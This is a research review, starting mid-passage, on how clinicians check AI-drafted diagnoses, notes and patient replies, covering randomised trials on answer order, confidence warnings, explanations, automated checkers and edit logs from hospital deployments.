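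The second model was told to rely only on the notes and keep any uncertainty they expressed. A model that does so will repeat a hedged diagnosis, so it would be harsh to call this a failure. The two readers rated most accurate on the original records also repeated the most overcalls, which suggests that a better summariser may pass on more of the mistakes already in the record.

The error is also harder for a clinician to catch in the later summary than in the first note. Checking the first note against the conversation would have shown that nobody suspected the diagnosis. But the chart now contains that note, so checking the later summary against the chart would suggest that someone did. Links from each statement to its source wouldn't help, because they would lead back to the overcall in the note. Overall quality scores didn't help either, since they barely changed when an overcall was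 present.

AI-written text caused a smaller problem even when it contained no deliberate distortion. Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records until they made up as much as half the text. Models working from these records wrote hospital courses slightly less similar to the clinicians' own than when the records were padded with copied human text. When summaries made up half the text, accuracy ratings were also almost half a point lower out of five. Having a model reword copied notes made almost no difference, so the effect came from the summaries' content, not their style. The effect was small, about half the variation between repeated attempts at the same summary.

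There is less evidence that overcalls could harm patients. One clinician, a co-author, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries. For 22 of the pairs, the clinician agreed with the automated scoring on whether the diagnosis had spread. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions to be real overcalls, and most of the other ten to be a fair reading of the notes. Seven of the 14 overcalls had spread, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These figures can't be used to estimate how often overcalls spread, because the researchers chose the sample so that half the pairs showed spreading according to the automated scoring.

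The insertions were also artificial in that most used the formal title of a billing code, which clinicians seldom write in full. The insertions don't show how often real scribes make this kind of mistake. In the simulation, no clinician reviewed the altered note before the next model read it. About one in five overcalls would remain if reviewers removed them as often as the emergency clinicians removed unsupported additions, and nearly three in four would remain if reviewers noticed them only as often as wrong abbreviations.

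## Experiments that change the interface or the order of work

In the experiments with wrong advice or flawed drafts, most physicians worked with a plain recommendation or plain text. Designers can change when the physician sees the model's output, what appears beside it, and whether other software checks it first. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on written cases, and the design that seems safest has not always performed best.

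### Who answers first

A physician who sees the model's answer first may anchor on it, which helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. Having the physician answer first gives them a judgement of their own to compare with the model's, but their answer may then bias the model's output.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders of work between December 2024 and January 2025. Their tool was GPT-4 with a long set of written instructions. It suggested five diagnoses and seven next steps, then combined its analysis with the physician's in a table that showed where the two agreed and disagreed and included a critique of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the case with the tool before submitting final answers.

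The 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases and the 19-point scoring came from the 2024 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the tool and read its analysis before answering. In the model-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool, and then kept or revised those answers.

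Physicians who used the model first scored 85% on average, and those who used it second scored 82%. The adjusted difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

The 75% score for conventional resources comes from the answers that the model-second group gave before seeing the model's. The model-first gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) is thus a comparison between randomly assigned groups, while the model-second gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) is a before-and-after difference in the same people. Some of the second gain may come from looking at the case twice. Physicians who know that help is coming might also put less effort into a first answer, which would inflate both gains. This effect was probably small, because unaided physicians in the 2024 trial scored almost the same.

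The paper gives GPT-4's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. Everett and colleagues graded 30 of the analyses the tool produced for the model-first group, five for each case. They report a median of 89.5% in the discussion, so the 90% is probably a rounded median and the 87% a mean. The physicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Using 87%, model-first physicians closed about four fifths of the gap between conventional resources and the model alone, and model-second physicians closed a little over half, compared with about an eighth for physicians in the 2024 trial.

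Everett and colleagues attribute this improvement to the tailored tool, since the model alone scored about as well in both trials. This is plausible, partly because everyone had to paste in the whole case, so nobody got a poor answer by typing a short question. But no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and only 8% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

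Model-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) than model-second physicians on the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry four of the 19 points. The difference is about a third of a point per case. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because this was one of several secondary comparisons and the researchers used a simple t-test on individual cases, although each physician contributed three or four. Besides the order of work, the groups differed in how they saw the combined table. Model-first physicians could choose whether to see it, while model-second physicians were supposed to see it automatically, but the tool failed to display it in 10% of their cases.

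Seeing the model's analysis sometimes made physicians' answers worse. In the model-second group, the four-point score rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises totalled 102 points and the falls 13. Whether patients would benefit overall depends on what the lost points represent, since a one-point fall could mean a less useful test or a correct diagnosis downgraded to a merely plausible one.

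Asking the physician first also affected the model, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The researchers checked 29 analyses from each group, covering two of the six cases. When the model had received the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses of a physician working on the same case 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

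The model could list five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two of its own. But a physician who sees all three repeated may think a second opinion has confirmed them, when the model has partly copied them. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence that both are right.

A developer could avoid the problem by sending the model only the case and adding the physician's answers after the model responds. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a simulation with six models, supports separating the steps rather than relying on instructions. Biased statements from simulated patients made the models less accurate, and changes to the prompt gave limited protection. Dividing the work between a conversational model and a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy.

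Model-second physicians took 688 seconds per case and model-first physicians took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Six model-second physicians sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Without them, the difference grows to 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour to a 20-patient clinic if physicians used the tool for every patient.

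Advice may also be less useful when it comes late. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. Late suggestions did help in the trial by Everett and colleagues, perhaps because the physicians had to return to each answer and decide whether to keep it.

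### Judging first when the model fails

GPT-4 was usually right in that trial, so following it rarely led physicians to a wrong answer. The main argument for having physicians judge first is that it should help them notice when the model's advice is wrong. Recording their own answer before seeing the model's is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think for themselves.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants in Germany and an AI that got steadily worse at labelling recordings of heart sounds "normal" or "abnormal". The AI was not a language model, and the researchers had set its labels by hand.

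Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI classified 90% of the recordings correctly in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong. The researchers had told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. Half the participants saw the AI's label before hearing the sound. The other half listened and classified the sound first, then saw the label and could change their answer.

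Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder sounds don't explain the drop, because the unaided answers of participants who judged first did not become significantly less accurate. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every sound, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing the label, and those who saw the label first were right 65% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so those who judged first must have ended up agreeing with the AI about nearly half of the sounds.

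Based on the published standard deviations, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27, so the result doesn't establish that judging first did harm. But the interval is compatible with a benefit of only about 2 points at most in that block, where a benefit would have mattered most.

The participants seem to have doubted themselves more readily than the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell over the four blocks, even though their accuracy stayed about the same. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Committing to an answer first lets someone notice a disagreement with the AI but doesn't tell them who is right, so a participant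 who believed the AI was 96% accurate could reasonably defer to it.

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. The task was also narrower than diagnosis with a language model, because the one-word label gave participants no argument to examine, and they had no patient in front of them and no other findings.

Results outside medicine have been more encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues cite two studies of ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce it, and de Jong and colleagues reported the same in 2025 for a design that showed people only part of an explanation. But resisting wrong advice improves decisions overall only if people still accept right advice, and a step that makes them more attached to their own answers could lead them to accept less of both.

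Neither of these clinical experiments shows that judging first in every case, as Amoei and colleagues propose, makes final answers more accurate. But judging first gives a hospital the record of independent answers it needs to count how often its physicians abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve diagnostic skill. For notes and replies to patients, though, it would mean writing something before reading the draft, which would use up much of the time the draft was meant to save.

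### Warnings beside the advice

Clinicians do extra work in every case if they must make their own judgment before seeing the model's output. A warning is meant to direct that work to the cases that need it. This is the aim of trust calibration, which means matching scrutiny to how likely the output is to be wrong.

Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning after their first trial with planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

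The percentage was the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. A single rating of 99% would prevent a green light, so physicians would seldom see one.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered about half of that loss, though the interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians. If the warnings helped only in the three flawed cases, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. The scoring again gave most weight to the final diagnosis (Syfrah 2026,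 which republishes the trial's registration), so most of the gain probably reflects better diagnoses rather than fuller answers.

The warnings may have worked by making physicians more careful, as the preprint describes, but they also gave physicians new information. A red light meant that other software had flagged the recommendation as doubtful, and a physician could have rejected the advice for that reason alone, without examining the case more closely. The trial also showed the light together with ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so it can't separate their effects. A third group that saw only the usual accuracy would have shown how much a general reminder achieves.

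The distinction matters when the rating models share the error. The trial's registration lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendations. This overlap probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to rate them highly. It may well give high ratings to mistakes it makes itself.

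The warning can still work when one model is overconfident. If the usual accuracy is 85%, a rating of 95 from GPT-5.1 and 60 from each of the other two models average 72, and the light is still red. If all three models make the same mistake and rate it 95, the light is orange, which signals to the physician that a wrong recommendation has more support than usual. Such shared mistakes may not be rare, since Zöller and colleagues found that models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. The trial therefore probably overestimates how often the light would turn red for a real mistake. Before buying such a system, a hospital could collect the advising model's errors on the hospital's own cases and count how many produce a red light.

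### Showing the model's reasoning

A light shows physicians how much to doubt the advice but not what is wrong with it. An explanation might let them find the step where the reasoning fails.

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations with 101 US radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. GPT-4 diagnosed the cases from the text and images. One group of radiologists worked without its output. The other three groups saw, respectively, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

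| What GPT-4 showed | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no model, in points (95% CI) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the one listed first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, 7.2 points more than the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). But radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation, as the last column of the table shows. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

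Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, by one case in 20. That could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most. The reasoning may also have made correct diagnoses more convincing. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted it 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw only the diagnosis.

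The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not in first place. When the first diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists chose it anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. This would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they passed over correct diagnoses lower on the list.

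Everett and colleagues' tool also listed five diagnoses, and it helped. It showed the evidence for and against each one beside the physician's own suggestions, which gave physicians more information for choosing among them than a ranking would. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can only suggest that a list's content matters more than its length.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so they would have done better on average by copying its answers. An explanation that merely persuaded them would therefore have raised their scores. With a less accurate model, a persuasive explanation could lower them, as in Khanna and colleagues' study, where medical students did worse when wrong advice came with explanations. Spitzer and colleagues also note research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A physician can check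 whether the stated argument holds, but this doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Evidence beside the text

Reviewers of notes and summaries need to see where in the record each statement comes from more than they need an argument for it. A link to the source should make errors faster to find, which in Lijo's model of checking time both saves reviewers time and catches more errors. If 7% of drafts contain an error and the average time needed to find one falls from five minutes to two, the model's optimal checking time per draft falls from about ten and a half minutes to six, while the share of errors caught rises from 88% to 95%.

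That prediction still needs a direct test. Physicians in the pilot of linked heart failure summaries often worked more efficiently, but the whole summary was new, not just the links, so the result doesn't show how much the links contributed.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that helps physicians write reports for patients with conditions such as high blood pressure. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, drafts each section in a fixed form covering what happened, why it matters and what to do next. A chart of the relevant readings appears beside the text it supports, and the physician edits the text in place. The model is supposed to mark where data are missing.

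The editor also labels each patient urgent, in need of attention, or stable. The model proposes the label, but if a patient has missed an essential task, such as daily blood pressure checks, a simple rule makes the case urgent regardless of the model's proposal. A fixed rule can't catch unexpected problems, but it still works when the model misreads the conversation.

Three physicians used the editor on 24 reports and rated it on 12 questions from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as their usual practice of writing reports themselves. The average rating was 4.86. The physicians changed about 8% of the text and found one minor safety concern and no serious ones. With only 24 reports, serious problems could occur in as many as 12% of reports.

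The three physicians rated the time saved at 4.79 on average, so they felt that reviewing a draft took about as much effort as writing a report, which usually takes them at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, in which physicians verify everything, however good the draft is, because they are responsible for the result. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few physicians and their average ratings differed (4.00, 5.00 and 5.38).

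The charts had no clear benefit either. Physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, which the researchers describe as a strong rating, although 5 means no change. The pilot also couldn't show whether the charts helped physicians catch mistakes, because it had no planted errors and no group that reviewed the same drafts without charts. Neither this pilot nor the one on heart failure measured how often reviewers catch errors in text with its evidence attached. An experiment could measure this by planting the same errors in drafts with and without links.

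Software can also highlight phrases in a draft that it rates as doubtful. The traffic-light trial is only indirect evidence for this, since the physicians saw one rating for a whole recommendation. In a long note, highlighting might lead the reviewer straight to an error, or it might encourage them to skip the text that isn't highlighted. Links and highlighting can only mark words that are in the draft, so neither would have shown the staff in London that a summary had left out a patient's tonsillitis.

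### Software that checks the draft

A second program can look for errors before the clinician reads the draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built one for replies to patients at Stanford Health Care. It compares each draft with how clinicians answered similar messages before:

1. The software converts the patient's message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
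2. It searches an archive of past messages, matching the physician, department and specialty, and picks up to five whose numbers are most similar.
3. A language model receives the new message, the draft, information from the patient's record and the five past messages with the clinicians' replies. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
4. If it finds one, the model assigns the error to one or more of 59 categories, such as unclear instructions or a lack of empathy.

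The researchers compared this program with a version without the past messages. A physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts, and the researchers treated the physician's list of errors as correct.

| | Without past messages | With past messages |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged (the physician flagged 57) | 43 | 36 |
| Drafts with exactly the same error categories as the physician's | 33% | 50% |
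| Share of the physician's errors that the software found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the software's errors that the physician also reported | 23% | 44% |

Including past messages raised the F1 score, which combines the last two rows, from 0.256 to 0.500. The physician found nothing wrong with 43 of the drafts, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physician 43% of the time. The software agreed only slightly more often than that with past messages (50%), and less often without them.

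Even with past messages, the software flagged 21 fewer drafts than the physician, so it missed at least 21 of the 57 the physician considered faulty. The researchers had deliberately filled half of the sample with drafts the software had flagged, so in an ordinary inbox it would probably miss a larger share of the faulty drafts. Some of the disagreement may reflect one physician's standards, and a second physician might have agreed with the software more often.

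The software and the physician also flagged different kinds of problems. With past messages, the software flagged communication or readability problems in more drafts than the physician did (32 versus 16), but clinical reasoning problems in fewer (36 versus 54). A clinician who relied on the software would spend time on wording and miss some of the clinical problems.

The archive may also contain errors that clinicians missed in AI drafts, as most of the physicians did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Its replies date from October 2024 to January 2025, when clinicians were already receiving AI drafts, and each record contains the draft as well as the reply. The software would treat any such errors as examples of good practice and might approve the same mistake in a new draft. Using replies from before the clinic introduced AI drafts would avoid this, but they would gradually go out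 of date.

In the earlier calculation, clinicians who caught a third of the 70 unsafe replies in every 1,000 let 47 through. Suppose the software flags 58% of the unsafe replies and clinicians correct every one that it flags. If they still catch a third of the rest, 20 go out. If the absence of a flag reassures them and they catch only a tenth of the rest, 27 go out, still far fewer than 47.

However, clinicians may not act on every flag. In a larger sample of 1,570 drafts, the software flagged about 20%. At that rate, it would flag about 200 of the 1,000 replies, and only one flag in five would be on an unsafe reply. If clinicians dismissed half of the correct flags, 40 unsafe replies would go out, not many fewer than without the software. Chen and colleagues compared the software's judgements with a physician's but did not test whether its flags changed what clinicians sent. Of the automated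 checks described here, only the traffic light was tested in a randomised comparison of physicians' answers.

Researchers have built similar checkers for clinical notes. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a public collection of 3,848 clinical texts. Annotators with clinical training had planted one error in about half of them. In one text, the diagnosis is a narrowed heart valve, but the examination points to a thickened heart muscle. The models had to detect whether each text contained an error, find the sentence and correct it.

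Giving the models ten random examples of checked texts helped them find more errors but also produced more false alarms. Choosing the ten examples most similar to the text cut the false alarm rate by about 15% and raised the share of erroneous sentences found by 5% to 10%, so retrieving similar cases helped with notes as well as messages.

Ahmed and colleagues report that in earlier tests on the same collection, the best models were right about 70% of the time when judging whether a text contained an error. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, because roughly half of the texts contain an error. Real notes probably contain fewer errors of this kind, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. For example, if 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error, a checker that flags 70% of the notes with an error and 30% of those without will flag 35 notes with an error and 285 correct ones, so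 almost nine in ten flags will be false.

These checkers also analyse the note without any record of the consultation. They can flag a diagnosis that contradicts the findings, but not a symptom that the scribe left out or a plausible drug that nobody mentioned. To catch those, the software would have to compare the note with the transcript, and it would still miss a drug name that was transcribed incorrectly, because the same wrong name would appear in both.

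## Records of drafting tools in daily use

Hospitals that use drafting tools have a different kind of evidence from the experiments. Their record systems store the model's draft, the text the clinician finally sent or signed, the signer's name and the time of each click. Software can compare the draft with the final text and list every word the clinician inserted, deleted or replaced.

Edit logs don't show whether the draft was right. A clinician may rewrite a correct sentence to suit their style, or leave a wrong one alone because they skimmed it. The size of an edit is no guide either, since correcting a drug dose may change one word while removing a friendly closing line may change ten. Few researchers have checked edits against the recording or the chart to see whether they fixed errors.

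### Replies to patients

Stanford Health Care tried GPT-4 drafts of replies to real portal messages for five weeks in July and August 2023. The 162 clinicians, mostly physicians, worked in primary care and gastroenterology. Each draft came with two buttons, one to start from the draft and one to start from a blank reply. The average clinician chose the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. Clinicians who answered many messages tended to use drafts less, so drafts were used for about 14.5% of all 9,621 such replies.

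The log also timed each reply from when the clinician opened the message until they sent the answer. Replies took 4 minutes 20 seconds on average before the pilot, and this did not change significantly. The best estimate is an increase of 12 seconds, and the published standard deviation implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds shorter to 29 seconds longer.

Clinicians nevertheless said that their work had become lighter. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, average scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 for task load and from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4 for work exhaustion. The 14-point drop in task load is surprisingly large for a tool that people used in about one reply in seven. Editing may feel easier than composing, as it did for the ophthalmologists in India. But fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, those who liked the tool may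 have been more willing to answer, and the pilot had no comparison group.

A larger deployment at NYU Langone Health had similar results. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. When staff saw a draft, they started from it 19.4% of the time, and this share rose slightly as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for those written from scratch.

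A saving of 24 seconds on a fifth of replies averages less than five seconds per reply, which the Stanford pilot was too small to detect. If clinicians spend six seconds looking at each draft they reject, the saving disappears. Even the 24 seconds may overstate the benefit of the drafts, because clinicians probably accepted them for simpler messages, and the 355 seconds may include time spent reading drafts they discarded. NYU Tandon likewise reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving.

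One response to this would be to offer drafts only for messages where they are likely to help, as the researchers in the NYU study suggest. Staff there preferred short, readable and informative drafts. The system would also have to suit different readers, since physicians favoured a concise, neutral tone and support staff were more receptive to a warm one. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports survey comments in which physicians disagreed about tone. One said that the empathic tone made sending a reply feel better, while others disliked how "overly nice" the drafts were.

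In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies of drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Frequent editing does not prove that clinicians checked the drafts carefully, as the experiment by Biro and colleagues showed.

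Published logs also come from hospitals that went ahead with a tool. Ohio State University's medical centre did not go beyond a pilot with its physicians. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which six primary care clinicians reviewed drafts by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in a spreadsheet beside the patients' messages. Analysts revised the model's instructions over several rounds in response to the clinicians' comments. Two physicians dropped out early, and the rest voted unanimously against adopting the tool. They said that reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental load and that the record system already had features that did much the same job.

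Two physicians then assessed 201 drafts from the last rounds. About a quarter had only strengths, about a quarter had only weaknesses, and the rest had both. Among the 139 replies to general messages, at least one reviewer judged 11 (8%) to be wrong, and 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know. The reviewers did not have the patients' charts, so they could not have noticed a draft that contradicted the record. The drafts were written by GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models and had very little of the chart. For general messages, it was given the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but no test results or medication list.

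### The Dartmouth analysis

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) announces an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. It says the portal uses AI to draft replies, which gives the impression that physicians had been editing those drafts at work.

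In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of the conversations, which dated from January 2020 to September 2024, as training data and tested models on much smaller sets taken from the rest. The hospital had not adopted language model drafting for live messages, so the models wrote their drafts afterwards, and software compared each draft with a clinician's reply.

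Most of those replies were written for the study, not sent to patients. For one set of 300 real messages, four paid primary care nurses wrote new answers and were asked what they would include if they had unlimited time. Clinicians answered a second set of 100 partly synthetic messages in the same way. Only the third set, of 300 messages, used replies that clinicians had actually sent, and the paper's main results come from the first two sets.

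The software estimates how much a clinician would have to change. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for the content of each one in the draft. Suppose that the draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has five, two of which are already in the draft. The clinician would then have to delete eight sentences and write three. The score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of sentences in both texts:

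score = (2 × 2) / (10 + 5) = 0.27

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what a good reply contains, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing, but their baseline is a clinician who deletes the entire draft and then writes the entire reply. In the example, that would take 15 changes, compared with 11 when using the draft. A clinician who starts with an empty box only writes five sentences. With the draft, they write three, but they also have to read ten and delete eight.

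Whether that saves time depends on how long reading and deleting take. A clinician can delete a whole paragraph at once, so eight deletions may be quick, but only after deciding that nothing in it is worth keeping. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that the benefit would be substantial only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft. The drafts in the tests needed far more editing than that, and even Gemini's contained roughly four sentences to delete for each one to keep.

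A draft can score low without being wrong, however. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the average score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways. A hospital's logs could therefore show heavy editing even if all the model's drafts were safe.

The study is more informative about the kinds of content in drafts. The table gives the share of replies with each kind, averaged over the three sets of messages. The three models are small and open, each with about eight billion parameters.

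| Content | Clinicians | Models with minimal instructions | Models trained on past replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% |
| Medical plan | 19% | 82% | 26% |

When given minimal instructions, the models usually answered straight away, while clinicians often asked for more information first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone who checked the draft only for false statements might not have thought to ask this.

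The gap may be smaller in ordinary practice. The clinicians who wrote replies for the study had a separate text box for each kind of content, including the two kinds of question, which would have encouraged them to ask more. Drafts from the models trained on real replies contained hardly any questions, perhaps because busy clinicians don't ask many either. But a model can also fail to learn a habit that appears in only some of its training examples. Seegmiller and colleagues had more success with a method that rewrites drafts to improve each kind of content and then trains the model to prefer the better versions. It raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29% and the share with questions about medication to 20%.

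### Errors in scribe notes

The most direct evidence of ambient scribe errors in live use comes from the pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians rated 356 of their 7,545 notes. About a third of the rated drafts had some fault. The table gives the results from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where a rating of 4 or 5 means the error poses a potentially serious or imminent risk of harm if nobody corrects it.

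| Fault in the draft | Notes affected, of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common fault, but hallucinations were more often serious. One draft contained a made-up instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another contained a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The serious omissions included a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Of the rated notes, 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error. If those notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had one.

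The rated drafts may not have been typical. The researchers asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, which would have produced 620 ratings, but the physicians completed little more than half of these. They may have skipped the form on their busiest days or after their most complicated visits, when errors might be more likely, and this would make the 5.3% too low. It would be too high if bad drafts made them keener to fill in the form. The ratings also give extra weight to physicians who seldom used the scribe. Physicians made from 10 to 809 notes each, but half of them rated 11 or fewer.

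Having physicians rate their own notes is probably a bigger problem than the choice of notes. They usually rated them within a few hours of the visit, when their memory was fresh, but did not check the drafts against a recording. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, cites one study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error, about twice the share in the Davis pilot. The difference could come from the scribes or from what each study counted as an error, but it is also what we would expect if physicians miss many of the errors in their own notes.

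The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. If serious errors were as common in those 143 as in the rated notes, about eight notes with serious errors went into patients' records. The true number may be lower, because physicians are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is good. The researchers could have tested this by checking whether physicians corrected the rated errors, but the paper reports the ratings and the edits separately.

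The share of words edited also varied between physicians, whose averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since the median was 34% in ear, nose and throat surgery and 8% in family practice. A physician who changes 2% of the words may have simple patients, have low standards of style or habitually sign without reading, and readers can't tell which from the vendor's figure.

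### What clinicians change and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined how 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, edited 200 notes drafted by two commercial AI scribes. The notes dated from September 2024 to August 2025. Software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edited passages, labelling each with one or more subjects.

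Orders, such as tests and procedures, came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 7.2% involved language style, meaning tone and how certain a statement sounds, so clinicians were mostly changing clinical content. These figures don't measure how often drafts need correction, because the researchers selected only notes that clinicians had edited.

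They also can't show how many of the changes corrected a mistake. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (BID means twice a day). That looks like a correction, since measuring a dose of this epilepsy drug in pumps makes little sense. Another expanded "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", which makes a true statement more precise. The researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not verify the drafts or the edits, so some changes may have introduced errors.

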